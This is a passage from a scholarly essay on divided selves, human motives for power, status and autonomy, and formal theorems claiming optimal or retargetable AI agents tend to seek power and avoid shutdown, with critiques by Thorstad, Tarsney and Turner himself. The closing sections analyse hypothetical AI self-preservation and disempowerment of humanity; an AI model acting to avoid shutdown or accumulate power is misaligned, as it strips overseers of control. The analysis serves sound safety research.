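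### Bargaining with later selves

The psychiatrist George Ainslie divided the person over time. In *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control* (Ainslie, 2012), he argued that people discount future rewards along a hyperbola, which falls steeply at first and then flattens. In its simplest form, the present value of a reward of size A after a delay D is

V = A / (1 + kD)

where k measures impatience. Consider again the man who wants to watch another episode at midnight. Suppose that watching is worth 6 to him immediately, being rested is worth 10 tomorrow, and k is 1 per day. Sleep is worth only 10/2 = 5 to him now, so he watches.

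Ainslie argued that the man has more reason to go to bed if he treats tonight as a test case for similar nights. Suppose he expects to do whatever he does tonight on the next three nights too. Watching on all four nights is worth 6 + 3 + 2 + 1.5 = 12.5 to him now, while sleeping on all four is worth about 5 + 3.3 + 2.5 + 2 = 12.8, so he goes to bed without anyone else stopping him from watching.

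But he would most like to watch tonight and sleep on the other three nights, which is worth about 13.8. He would have the same wish each night, and if he always acted on it, he would never get any rest. Ainslie compared this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but all do worse if everybody cheats. The players are the man's motives on different nights. He can keep them cooperating with a personal rule such as "no episodes after eleven". A clear rule makes it harder for him to claim that tonight is an exception, although he might still make one for his birthday.

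The comparison has a weakness, because tomorrow's self can't punish tonight's, who will have already enjoyed the episode. Tonight's choice must therefore influence later choices, not just indicate what they will be. *Willpower and Personal Rules* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2004) suggests how it might. People remember their past motives imperfectly, so they judge their willpower by what they did, and a lapse makes later restraint less likely. This explanation requires only one agent with an imperfect memory.

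### Subagents in AI discussion

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, argued in *The Society of Mind* (1986) that intelligence comes from the interaction of many simple agents, none of which is intelligent. When a child builds a tower of blocks, for example, an agent called Builder relies on simpler agents that find a block, pick it up and put it in place. Builder can conflict with Wrecker, an agent whose goal is to knock the tower down. If the conflict lasts too long, it weakens the agent in charge of playing with blocks, and a rival such as hunger may take over.

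Minsky also described how one agent might exploit another. When he grew sleepy while working on a problem, he imagined that a rival professor was about to solve it, and his anger stopped him from falling asleep. The rival had never been interested in such problems. In Minsky's terms, the part of him that wanted to work had used anger to keep him awake. One could also describe Minsky as a single agent who wanted to work and knew a trick for staying awake.

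Kaj Sotala brought similar ideas to LessWrong, a forum where people had long debated AI risk, in a series of posts starting in 2019. He drew partly on Internal Family Systems, a form of psychotherapy that treats conflicting feelings and impulses as parts of a person. In *Building up to an Internal Family Systems model*, he imagined designing a robot that had to avoid repeating past disasters. Some of its subsystems would watch for situations like those that had gone badly before and could take control to prevent another disaster. He suggested that human minds might contain similar protective parts.

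*Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* (Sotala, 2019) asked how a mind made of subagents could behave coherently. Sotala considered people coherent if they switch to a better strategy for their goals when they become aware of one, which is different from having preferences that don't contradict one another. He proposed that people switch when the mind as a whole is confident enough that the new behavior is better, no powerful subagent strongly objects, and they have enough time and energy to consider a change. He explained akrasia as disagreement among subagents. For example, a woman may believe she should ask for a promotion but keep putting it off because a part of her that learned to fear humiliation blocks every attempt.

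Sotala's account fits the way many people experience inner conflict, but so does a simpler one, in which the woman wants a promotion and fears being turned down. Showing that the fear belongs to a subagent would require evidence that it leads to behavior one person's mixed feelings wouldn't produce.

### What the models rule out

A model that doesn't limit the number of selves in advance can fit almost any set of choices, so a good fit is no evidence for it. In *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models*, Ambrus and Rozen (2015) studied models in which several selves, each with its own utility function, jointly choose from a menu. The way their preferences combine can depend on what is on the menu. They measured irrationality by counting violations of the rule that removing an option nobody chose shouldn't change the choice. The woman who switched from the cookie to fruit when there was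 no cake broke this rule once. Ambrus and Rozen proved that, under an additional assumption about how preferences combine, five selves per violation are generally enough to reproduce a person's choices. Someone who broke the rule three times would then generally need at most fifteen selves.

Having many selves does not always make a person inconsistent either. If each self's utility had a fixed weight, the total would be another utility function, and a person with a hundred selves would choose as consistently as someone with one. In the models that produce inconsistent choices, the balance among the selves has to shift with the available options, the time or the person's state of mind, and most of the explanation comes from the theory of how it shifts.

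Economic models that divide a person into several agents do make testable predictions. Fudenberg and Levine's model predicts that people will spend all of a small cash windfall but save much more of it if it goes into a bank account, because restricting tomorrow's spending is easier than resisting spending cash in hand. If people treated the two windfalls alike, the model would be wrong. In *Timing and Self-Control* (2012), Fudenberg and Levine also found that this kind of model implausibly implies that making two decisions at once differs from making them an instant apart, and they revised it.

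Ainslie's account predicts that people will be more patient when they choose for a whole series of occasions at once, and Kirby and Guastello found this pattern among students in 2001. But the four-night calculation involves only one man adding up discounted rewards, so the result supports Ainslie's explanation of willpower without showing that a person's successive selves are separate agents. Minsky's and Sotala's accounts rule out much less, because they allow any number of parts and don't specify in advance what each part wants or how strong it is.

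### Korsgaard on the unity of agency

The philosopher Christine Korsgaard argued that agency requires unity. In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* (1989), she observed that a person has only one body to act with. Someone who wants both to stay and to leave has to settle the conflict before doing either, however many systems their brain contains. She added that when people deliberate, they think of themselves as something over and above their desires that chooses among them. In her view, unity also has to extend over time, because most of what people do, from keeping a friendship to having a career, makes sense only if they expect to continue doing it.

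In *Self-Constitution* (2009), Korsgaard contrasted two pictures of inner conflict. In one, reason and appetite fight, and the winner controls the body. She objected that the resulting movement would be the work of something inside the person rather than the person's own action. Korsgaard instead compared a person to a city with a constitution. Appetite makes proposals, reason decides on behalf of the whole, and the decision belongs to the person as a law belongs to a city.

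This argument is about what makes a movement count as somebody's action, so experiments on habits or intuitions can't refute it. But it doesn't show that the brain has a single center of control. A coalition government passes one budget even when its parties disagree about most of it, and it may pass a very different one next year. The gym members who overestimated their visits also had only one body each, but that didn't make them keep to their plans. The argument would be even weaker for the software agents Bostrom imagined, which could copy themselves and act in many places at once.

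Korsgaard's argument suggests that a literal subagent would have to keep its own goal across different situations and find new ways to pursue it, even when the rest of the person resisted. The intuitions in De Neys's model and the habits in the two-step task do nothing like this. The best candidate is a case like that of a smoker who hides her cigarettes in the evening and searches the house for them in the morning, since she is resourceful both times. But she uses the same memory, reasoning and knowledge of the house in the morning as in the evening, and the difference is how much she wants to smoke. The evidence therefore fits one agent with conflicting processes and shifting preferences better than it fits several agents.

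## How much power people seek, and where the motive comes from

Bostrom observed that people usually seek resources far beyond their basic needs, while Thorstad pointed out that hardly anyone seeks total control over humanity. Both can be right, because people differ widely in how much power they want, and power in the broad sense covers several things that the same person may want to different degrees.

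Researchers usually study power, status, autonomy and wealth separately. Power over others is the ability to decide what happens to them, status is the respect and willing deference that other people give someone, and autonomy is control over one's own affairs. A prison guard has power over inmates but may have little status. A retired violinist may have status among former pupils who still ask her advice, but she can't make them practice. Evidence that people want one of these things is therefore only weak evidence that they want the others.

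### Status

Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015), in *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?*, reviewed research from psychology, economics, anthropology and other fields. They counted a motive as fundamental if satisfying it affects people's well-being, people work to satisfy it, it doesn't derive from another motive, and it appears in people of every kind. On their account, people give status to those who seem able and willing to help them reach their goals. People defer voluntarily to someone with high status, whereas they defer to someone with power because they have to.

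In one laboratory study, 88 percent of participants wanted the first or second rank in their group. In a study of groups that people already belonged to, such as workplaces and sports teams, 55 percent wanted to be at or near the top. In a survey of 1,500 office workers, seven in ten said they would give up a raise for a grander job title. File clerks, for instance, preferred the title "data storage specialist" to a raise. Across 123 countries, people who felt respected tended to report greater well-being.

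Anderson and colleagues argued that wanting to be liked doesn't fully explain why people want status, because status still predicted well-being after researchers adjusted for how accepted people felt. People also protect their status in ways that don't make them more popular. For example, business students who cared more about their classmates' respect asked fewer of them for help, although asking someone for help can make that person like you more.

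Some participants preferred a low rank, but in later experiments people generally chose a lower rank when they believed the group expected it of them. The reviewers concluded that the participants who preferred a low rank had not really wanted less status, but their desire for status was still weak enough for other people's expectations to override it. The evidence that the motive is universal is thinner than the rest, because few studies compared cultures. Some of the research measured status by formal rank in an organization, which usually brings power and money too.

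### Power over other people

It is hard to show that people want power over others for its own sake, because such power nearly always brings other things they want. In 1938, the philosopher Bertrand Russell distinguished two kinds of politician. One enters politics to get certain laws passed, while the other wants success and adopts whatever program will bring it. Both may run for the same office and give the same speeches.

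Gomez-Martinez and Herz (2025), in *Who wants Power?*, designed an experiment to separate the two motives. Each participant first made ten choices between two ways of paying a pair of strangers. One gave each stranger 2,000 points, and the second gave one stranger 3,000 points and the other an amount that varied. By adjusting that amount, the researchers found an unequal split that the participant considered just as good as the equal one. They then presented her with the same two splits for a new pair of strangers. She could pay to choose between them herself or leave the choice to another participant.

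Her own earnings didn't depend on which split the strangers got, she had no preference between the splits, and she chose in private, so if she paid, it was for the power to decide. The researchers also offered her bonuses for deciding, to find out whether she would give up money to avoid deciding.

The researchers recruited 1,800 people online in the United States, Mexico, the United Kingdom, Germany, Poland and Portugal, and found a point of indifference for 1,514 of them. Of these, 41.4 percent would pay to decide, 39.8 percent would pay nothing either way, and 18.8 percent would pay to avoid deciding. Those who wanted to decide would give up an average of 8.2 percent of their 2,000 points, worth about 14 pence. Men and women didn't differ significantly. People who would pay more tended to care less about equality and to view army rule and strong leaders who ignore parliament more favorably.

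People whose first-stage choices were perfectly consistent paid 44 points on average, nearly as much as the average of 50 in the whole sample. The payments therefore seem to reflect a real desire for power, rather than errors in estimating people's points of indifference, which could have led them to pay simply to get the split they preferred. But the experiment shows only that many people would give up a few pence for power.

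In *The Allures of Power*, Gidseg (2025) let people buy power in a laboratory at the University of Arizona. Each buyer and her partner started with $12.30. She could spend up to $2 on the ability to change her partner's earnings, and the more she spent, the more she could change them. In one round, 50 cents let her add or subtract up to $1. Buyers often paid for more power than they used. Many also spent as much for power over their partner's points, which were worthless, as for power over real earnings.

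The buyers used their power in very different ways:

| What participants did when they could change a partner's earnings | Share |
|---|---|
| Raised them in some rounds and cut them in others | 37% |
| Raised them at least once and never cut them | 28% |
| Bought power once or never | 24% |
| Cut them at least once and never raised them | 10% |

Gidseg concluded that people liked having a range of options for what would happen to someone else. Recognition didn't seem to matter, since people bought about as much power whether or not their partners would learn what they had done. But participants could do little in a round except buy power or decline it, and some may have spent a few cents out of curiosity or boredom. Gidseg partly allowed for this by treating a single purchase as a possible mistake, though anyone who bought out of boredom in several rounds would still have counted as wanting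 power.

### Freedom from other people

People may want a powerful position mainly so that nobody can tell them what to do. The psychologist Joris Lammers and his colleagues tested this in nine studies, published in 2016, with participants in Europe, the United States and India. People who thought of power as bringing autonomy wanted it more, but those who thought of it as influence over others did not. Gaining autonomy also reduced the desire for power, while gaining influence did not.

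These results seem to conflict with the experiments in which people paid to control strangers' earnings, perhaps because the researchers measured different things. Gomez-Martinez and Herz showed that some people place a small value on influence alone, while Lammers and his colleagues studied what makes people want a powerful position. People could value influence slightly and still want a promotion mostly for other reasons.

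*The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) measured how much people would sacrifice to keep control of a decision. One participant, the principal, could choose a project and decide how much effort to put into it, or let another participant, the agent, make both decisions. More effort made the project more likely to succeed but cost more, and the principal and agent could prefer different projects. The principal stated the lowest effort from the agent at which she would give up control. At that level of effort, she was indifferent between the gamble of keeping control and the gamble of giving it up.

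Later, the principals priced the same two gambles as ordinary lotteries, with no decisions attached. If they placed no value on control itself, they should have priced the two equally. On average, they valued the gamble in which they gave up control about 17 percent more than the one in which they kept it, which means they had earlier been willing to accept a worse gamble to stay in charge. Since the decision affected both players' earnings, the premium may combine a desire for autonomy with a desire for influence.

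Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026), in *Choosing (not) to choose*, isolated autonomy with a method much like that of Gomez-Martinez and Herz. They found two lotteries that a participant considered equally good, then asked what she would pay to choose between them for herself instead of having someone else choose for her. The results from 1,422 people can be set beside those for power over others:

| What the participant could decide | Would pay to decide | Would pay nothing either way | Would pay to avoid deciding |
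|---|---|---|---|
| How to split money between two strangers | 41.4% | 39.8% | 18.8% |
| Which of two lotteries to play herself | 53.8% | 19.1% | 27.1% |

More people would pay for autonomy than for influence, but more would also pay to give up autonomy than to give up influence. The samples and stakes differed, so small gaps between the two rows mean little. In another version of the autonomy experiment, a coin toss instead of another person would make the choice if the participant didn't. The average amount people would pay fell by half, which suggests that they were partly paying to keep another person from deciding for them.

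Not every study finds that people value choice on average. *The Value of Choice* offered a large German sample a lottery that the researchers had already selected or a further choice between two others. On average, participants placed a negative value on the further choice, although about 41 percent valued it positively. They also leaned toward the preselected lottery, so this experiment differs from the earlier one in more than the nationality of its participants. Nationality may matter too, since Freundt and Herz's *A Cross-Country Study of Preferences for Choice Autonomy* found a preference for choosing in large samples from nine countries, with stark differences between countries.

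### Leadership, public office and wealth

Fewer people want positions of power when they have to consider everything those positions involve. In a 2014 survey of 3,625 American workers for the recruitment company CareerBuilder, 34 percent said they wanted a leadership position, and 7 percent aimed for senior management. About half of those who didn't want to lead said they were satisfied in their current jobs, and about a third didn't want to sacrifice their work-life balance.

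Public office attracts fewer still. The Pew Research Center estimated in 2014 that about 2 percent of Americans had ever run for elected office. Political scientists Jennifer Lawless and Richard Fox surveyed more than 4,000 high school and college students for their book *Running from Office* (2015). About nine in ten had no interest in running, and many disliked what they had seen of politics.

These figures measure how attractive such positions are overall, including the long hours, public criticism and risk of failure. In Carlsmith's terms, they reflect incentives as much as motivation.

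In 2022 the psychologists Paul Bain and Renata Bongiorno published a study that removed most of these drawbacks. They asked nearly 8,000 people in 33 countries to imagine their absolutely ideal life and choose how much money they would want in it. Participants chose among imaginary lotteries with prizes from $10,000 to $100 billion and equal odds of winning. In 86 percent of the countries, a majority chose $10 million or less.

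An agent that valued money only for its usefulness would normally have picked $100 billion, because it could give away or ignore whatever it didn't need. In every country, a minority of people did pick it. The others may have thought that so much money would spoil their lives, or that wanting it was greedy, and the choice was only hypothetical. Even so, the answers don't fit well with the idea that people in general want as much wealth as they can get. They fit better with Bostrom's observation, since $10 million is far more than anyone needs to live on.

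How much power people want therefore varies greatly from person to person, and it also depends on the kind of power. Most people want respect and prefer to make their own choices. Perhaps two in five will pay a little to control what happens to strangers, a third of American workers want to lead, and very few people run for office.

### Power as a means

One explanation for these desires is that power is useful. In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes defined a person's power as their present means of getting some apparent future good. This is close to the definition in the power-seeking argument, but Hobbes did not assume that people have a single goal. In chapter 11, he denied that there is any final aim or highest good, because he thought happiness was moving continually from one desire to the next.

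Although people have no common goal, Hobbes concluded that all mankind has "a perpetual and restless desire of power after power, that ceaseth only in death". He reasoned that a person wants to be able to satisfy her future desires as well as her present one, even if she doesn't yet know what they will be, so she has a reason to want whatever will help with most of them.

Hobbes thought some people seek more power out of insecurity rather than greed. They would be content with a moderate amount if they could be sure of keeping it. For example, a farmer with enough grain for the winter might build a wall to stop his neighbors from stealing it. They could still climb the wall, so he hires guards, and then he needs more land to feed the guards. Each step is reasonable even if he wants only to eat until spring. But his neighbors see the guards and hire their own, which makes him less safe again.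 Hobbes observed that even kings, who have the most power, try to secure it with laws at home and wars abroad.

This explanation requires foresight but very little unity, because the farmer would have the same reason to build a wall even if he changed his mind every month about what to do with his life. It also requires insecurity, because he could stop once he had enough if a reliable court and police force protected his grain. So if Hobbes is right, people should seek more power when they feel threatened and lose interest in any form of power that stops helping them.

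### Power as an evolved drive

The second explanation, which the drive version of the anthropomorphism charge relies on, is that natural selection gave people a desire for rank. If high-ranking ancestors had more surviving children, people could have inherited a desire for rank that they feel without working out what rank is good for, just as they feel hunger without knowing about calories.

The anthropologists Christopher von Rueden and Adrian Jaeggi examined this possibility in 2016 by combining 288 results from 46 studies of men in 33 nonindustrial societies. The studies measured status by wealth, political influence, hunting ability or physical strength, and reproductive success by measures such as how many children a man had and how many survived. The overall correlation between status and reproductive success was 0.19, compared with 0.80 for nonhuman primates. It was about as strong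 among foragers as among farmers and herders, so the link probably didn't begin with agriculture.

A correlation of 0.19 is modest, with status accounting for less than 4 percent of the variation in reproductive success, but natural selection can act on small advantages over many generations. More seriously, the result shows only that rank could have been worth wanting. Men might have pursued it deliberately to help feed their families, and it would then have had the same association with the number of children. The study also covered only men, while Anderson and colleagues found little evidence that the desire for status differs between men and women.

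An evolved drive should sometimes lead people to seek or defend rank even when doing so does them more harm than good. Anderson and colleagues cited a study in which the psychologists Margo Wilson and Martin Daly examined killings in Detroit and found that threats to status were the most common cause of fatal conflicts between men. A typical case began with something as trivial as whose turn it was at a pool table. It seems unlikely that these men had calculated that the dispute was worth a life. Yet a reputation for backing down can be dangerous in a neighborhood where the police offer little protection, so an angry response might still help a man protect himself, a purpose Hobbes would recognize.

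### Power as a learned value

The third explanation is that people first want power because it is useful, then come to want it for itself. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill observed that money is worth only what it will buy, yet many people come to want it for itself and may want to have it more than to use it. He thought people first value money as a means to happiness, then associate it with the things it brings, and eventually count having it as part of their happiness. He said the same of power and fame.

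The American psychologist Gordon Allport developed a more general version in the 1930s, which he called the functional autonomy of motives. He argued that a motive can outlast the need that produced it. A woman who grew up poor may learn to save because she has to. At seventy, with more money than she could spend, she may still feel uneasy whenever her balance falls.

On this view, people should come to want whatever has regularly been useful or rewarding in their own lives, including things that didn't exist when the human brain evolved. What they want should depend on where they grew up and what happened to them there. They should also keep wanting something for some time after it stops being useful.

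### Telling the explanations apart

One way to test whether people inherit a desire for power is to look at forms of power too new for evolution to have shaped. Among the Tsimane', an indigenous people of the Bolivian Amazon, men who earn more money spend a larger share of it on conspicuous goods such as watches and radios, according to research by von Rueden that Anderson and colleagues cited. Early humans had no such goods, so the men can't be acting on an inherited desire for a fixed list of objects. They may still have inherited a general desire for respect, which people satisfy in whatever way works locally. What earns respect varies between groups. In one university research group, status depended on technical skill and had nothing to do with income.

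A better test is to take away the usefulness of power and see whether people still want it. If Hobbes's explanation is right, they won't. In the six-country study, 39.8 percent of people fit that prediction because they would pay nothing either way, but 41.4 percent would pay to decide between two splits they considered equally good. People in Gidseg's experiment also paid for power over worthless points. Research on status offers similar evidence. Anderson and colleagues cited an experiment in which people in five countries gave up chances to earn money to win applause.

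So usefulness can't be the whole explanation. But these experiments don't show whether the remaining desire is evolved or learned, because both explanations predict that people will sometimes want power when it is useless. A person who has benefited from being in charge all her life may still like being in charge during a ten-minute experiment. The average payment for power over others was more than three times as high in Mexico as in the United States, which may favor learning. But an evolved desire could also be stronger in some surroundings than in others, and neither sample represented its whole country.

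If people seek power to gain control over their lives, they should want less power once they have that control another way. In *Power and Choice*, Inesi, Botti and colleagues (2011) proposed that power over others and choice for oneself can substitute for each other because both provide a sense of control. *It's All About Control*, the Association for Psychological Science's summary of their findings, reports that people without power want more choice and people with plenty of choice strive less for power. This agrees with Lammers and his colleagues' finding that gaining autonomy reduced the desire for power, and with Hobbes's view that a secure person could stop seeking power.

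Status may work differently. In a negotiation experiment that Anderson and colleagues described, researchers told randomly chosen participants that they were among the most respected people in their industry. These participants then cared more about winning the other side's respect than participants who weren't told this. Other studies found that people would pay more to avoid losing status than to gain it. Hobbes could explain this as fear of losing something useful, but participants in a short experiment had little to fear.

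Power's usefulness probably explains most of the effort people put into gaining it outside the laboratory, where salaries, security and independence are at stake. The desire for power that remains when it has no practical use seems common but weak, at least when researchers measure it in pence. This desire may be both evolved and learned. Natural selection could have made people quick to learn what brings respect in their group. Anderson and colleagues gave both evolution and the present-day rewards of status as reasons to expect the motive.

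They also left a puzzle that none of the three explanations solves easily. Nearly everyone seems to want status, but psychologists usually treat the desire for power over others as a trait that only some people have, even though both status and power bring influence and access to scarce resources. One suggestion was that power is less secure than status, because people give respect willingly but form coalitions to remove a powerful person they dislike. If so, many people avoid power because having it can make them less safe, a reason Hobbes might have accepted.

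### The power motive and self-restraint

The psychologists David McClelland and David Winter tried to measure how strongly people want power. They doubted that people could report this accurately, so they asked participants to write stories about ambiguous pictures, such as one of a ship's captain talking to another man. Coders then counted themes of influencing, controlling or impressing others. Someone who wrote that the captain was ordering the man off the ship would score higher than someone who wrote that the two were discussing the weather.

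McClelland came to think that the effect of a strong power motive depended on self-restraint. He measured restraint by counting how often the word "not" appeared in the stories, on the theory that people who write it often tend to restrain their impulses. In research he and several colleagues published in 1972, men with a strong power motive and little restraint tended to drink heavily, while men with a strong power motive and high restraint were more likely to hold office in organizations.

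In 1982, he and Richard Boyatzis tested the idea on careers. The American telephone company AT&T had collected picture stories from new managers in the late 1950s and recorded how far they rose. McClelland and Boyatzis looked for a combination they called the leadership motive pattern: a power motive of at least moderate strength, a weaker desire for friendly relationships, and high restraint. Among managers in nontechnical jobs, those who showed this pattern when they joined tended to be at higher levels after eight and sixteen years. The pattern did not predict success among managers with engineering responsibilities, whose promotion may have depended more on technical skill.

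Later results were mixed. Winter reanalyzed the AT&T stories in 1991 and found that a measure of responsibility worked about as well as the count of "not", but this was not an independent replication because it used the same managers. Ruth Jacobs and McClelland reported in 1994 that the pattern predicted advancement over twelve years for women as well as men. But Edwin Cornelius and Frank Lane had found in 1984 that the pattern did not predict how well managers performed in a company that ran language schools, where managers with a stronger desire for friendly relationships did better.

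The measure is also open to doubt. A person may write quite different stories on two occasions, and how often she writes "not" is an indirect sign of how she behaves at work. The studies also measured success differently. Promotion shows that someone gained power within a company and good performance shows that she used it well, but a person might do either without the other.

The AT&T result is still useful evidence about how people gain power, because the researchers collected the stories years before they knew who would succeed. It suggests that a strong desire for power helped managers most when they could also restrain themselves. A manager who wants to run the department but insults her boss in a meeting may spoil her chances for years. Restraint is closer to execution coherence than to one consistent set of goals. It could help her carry out a plan to get promoted even if she hadn't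 decided what she wanted the promotion for.

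## How a divided agent can still pursue power

Power can be worth pursuing even for someone who hasn't decided what to do with it. Researchers have tried to formalize this idea mathematically. They began with a perfectly unified agent and later relaxed that assumption, so their results help show how much unity the pursuit of power requires.

### Keeping options open

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked how an agent would behave if it always acted optimally for its goal, but nobody knew what that goal was. In the final version, from 2021, they noted that Zador and LeCun, among others, had attributed fears of power-seeking AI to anthropomorphism. They answered that the tendency to seek power comes from the structure of the agent's environment.

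A small example shows how the argument works. A robot can either switch itself off permanently or go through a door. Behind the door are two rooms, A and B, and the robot can settle in either, but it can't come back.

The robot's goal is a reward function, which gives a number to every state the robot can be in. Suppose it cares about its average reward over an unlimited future, so that only the place where it ends up matters. If the three possible endings are worth 3, 2 and 1, there are six ways to assign the numbers:

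| Off | Room A | Room B | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Switch off |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Switch off |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Go through the door |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Go through the door |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Go through the door |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Go through the door |

Going through the door is best in four of the six cases, even though the robot has no urge to survive. More of the endings are behind the door, so the best one is more likely to be there.

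The general proof works by swapping rewards. If a reward function makes switching off the best choice, exchanging the reward for being off with the reward for room A makes room A the best ending, so the robot should go through the door. Different reward functions stay different after the swap, so going through the door is best under at least as many arrangements of the rewards as switching off is. Turner and colleagues compared this to a vote that the side with more options can't lose. The same reasoning applies to Pac-Man when a ghost is about to kill the player. Staying alive is best under most reward functions, although few of them resemble the game's real scoring.

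They defined the power of a state s as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the total reward the agent would collect by starting in s and acting perfectly. R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the formula subtracts because the agent is already there and can't change it. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent gives to each step compared with the one before. The fraction at the front keeps the result on the scale of a single step's reward. If every reward is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, the off state has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number, and the state just behind the door has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

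The result depends heavily on the robot's long horizon. If it cared only about its next step, it would compare the reward for being off with the reward for standing behind the door, and each would be equally likely to be higher. Even a farsighted agent can do better by taking a route that gives it less power. In another of the paper's examples, one route gives access to three endings and a more direct route to only two of them. The longer route gives more power, 3/4 compared with 2/3, but the direct route is best for two-thirds of goals.

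These theorems are about agents that always make the best choice for one fixed goal. Such agents are as unified as an agent can be, so the theorems don't apply directly to people. Turner and colleagues also warned that trained AI systems are rarely optimal, and that the theorems do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

### Redirecting an agent to new targets

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that agents are optimal. It requires only that an agent's decision-making be retargetable, which roughly means that changing some setting can redirect it from one kind of outcome to another.

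Suppose Pac-Man can die, eat a cherry or eat an apple. Call death A and the two fruits together B, and let p(A | θ) be the probability that he dies when the setting is θ. The setting might be a utility function, but it could be almost anything that influences his choice. His decision procedure is retargetable from A to B if some way of rearranging the settings turns every setting that favors death into one that favors fruit. If n different rearrangements do this and never produce the same setting twice, then among the rearrangements of any setting

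number with p(B | θ) > p(A | θ) ≥ n × number with p(A | θ) > p(B | θ)

A utility maximizer passes this test with n = 2, because its utility for death can be swapped with its utility for either fruit. Cruder procedures also pass. One picks an outcome at random and so survives two-thirds of the time, whatever its setting. Another takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only if the number is 1. A "stubborn" procedure that always chooses death fails the test, because no setting changes what it does.

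The definition doesn't require coherent preferences, stable goals or a single center of control. Suppose a man spends each week acting on whichever desire is strongest on Monday. His desires are the settings, and if most of them would be easier to satisfy with more money, he will save in most weeks.

A divided agent does need to be able to reach whatever it is currently aiming for. Turner and Tadepalli pointed out that turning a steering wheel at random is different from driving to a randomly chosen destination. In their analysis of the adventure game Montezuma's Revenge, the random procedure picks an ending by chance and then takes whatever steps lead there, so it has execution coherence but no lasting goal.

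It also matters whether the settings change which final outcome the agent pursues or only its next action. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player starts on a platform with five possible actions. Suppose only climbing down a ladder will keep the player alive. If the settings change which outcome the agent pursues, it will usually climb down, because most outcomes require the player to be alive. If they change only its next action, it will usually choose one of the other four actions and die. Grace's house-tidying machine, built from a huge number of reflexes, is closer to the second case, because changing one reflex would change how it moves without leading it to look for a new route to any outcome.

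Turner and Tadepalli speculated that more capable learning algorithms will generally be easier to redirect by changing their rewards. An early algorithm called DQN couldn't find its way out of the game's first room, so no change to its rewards could make it leave. If a better explorer stayed in the room to collect a key, designers could make it leave to find a sword by swapping the reward for a key with the reward for a sword.

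Their result is so broad partly because it requires so little. A procedure that picks outcomes at random "tends to seek power" in their sense, but it wouldn't give up anything to stay alive. The theorem is about which outcomes are common across settings, while the power-seeking that people fear also involves making sacrifices and overcoming resistance.

### When the results predict behavior

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, examined how far such results could help anyone predict what an agent will do. He returned to expected-utility maximizers, and assumed that they are certain their goals won't change. An agent has more power, on his account, if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries, meaning probability distributions over final outcomes. He compared several meanings of "wider" by asking how an agent with randomly generated goals would choose between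 two positions:

| What the more powerful position offers | How likely the agent is to choose it |
|---|---|
| All the other position's lotteries and some more | More likely than not |
| All the other position's lotteries, with room to go further in every direction | Almost certain |
| A copy of the other position's lotteries with some outcomes swapped, and some more | At least as likely as not |
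| Such a copy, with room to go further in every direction | More likely than not |

Survival usually fits the first row, because a living agent can nearly always do nothing and get the outcome that would have occurred without it. Money that helps with any goal comes close to fitting the second row. But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so often none of these comparisons applies.

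Suppose a company will send an employee to one of four cities, chosen at random. She can either rule out one city, which leaves a 1/3 chance of each of the others, or favor one, which gives it a 1/2 chance and each of the others 1/6. If she would be happy anywhere except one city, ruling it out guarantees that she will be happy, while favoring another gives her a 5/6 chance. If she would be happy in only one city, favoring it gives her a 1/2 chance, while ruling out another gives her 1/3. Nobody can say which option gives her more power without knowing something about what she wants. Tarsney used a general version of this case to prove that no ranking by power can cover every choice and still predict what agents with unknown goals will do.

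His results are most useful for predicting the behavior of agents that could gain absolute or nearly absolute power. An agent that could bring about any outcome with certainty could have whatever it liked best, so no expected-utility maximizer would prefer another position. The results are less useful in today's world, where nobody can hope for that much power, and pursuing power is risky and may rule out a quiet private life. This helps explain why someone might welcome a raise, which adds to her options, but have no interest in running for office, since holding office would replace some of her options with others.

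### Objections to counting goals

Turner and colleagues proved results about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, then conjectured that optimal agents would also accumulate resources at the expense of others. Thorstad did not dispute the proofs, but he argued that they don't establish that AI systems would be likely to disempower humanity, and he found little argument for the conjecture. He cited the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argued that disempowering people might even reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer agents to interact with.

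An agent can have power in the theorems' sense without reducing anyone else's. Tarsney imagined a group of friends so deferential that if any of them suggested a pizza topping, the rest would agree. Each friend has absolute power over the choice of topping. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way.

Thorstad also imagined replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent could never leave. For the robot at the fork, switching off might lead to ten rooms where it could count sheep. Ten of the twelve possible endings would then be in Dreamland, so under most reward functions the robot would do best by going there. If counting states this way predicts what agents will do, designers have an easy way to keep AI systems out of trouble. But if a sensible agent would regard all ten rooms as much the same, counting states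 was never a good way to predict whether it would avoid shutdown.

Thorstad also objected that rearranging an agent's values doesn't show which values it is likely to have. In his example, he would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If he could also blackmail or murder her, many more rearrangements of his values would favor a crime, but he would be hardly any more likely to commit one. Moral learning made his values what they are, and a superintelligent AI could learn about morality too. Thorstad (2024) had made a similar point about designers in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, arguing that a theorem that assumes designers use no judgment shows at most that they should use some.

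Turner and colleagues had partly conceded this. They noted that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but that it might be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner (2024) was much harsher about his own work. He called himself something of an expert on "irrelevant counting arguments", having written two papers on them, and regretted spending thousands of hours on the theorems. He thought he had been misled by the idea that training a system with rewards makes it pursue reward. Rewards control how strongly training changes the system, and the system may end up aiming at something else.

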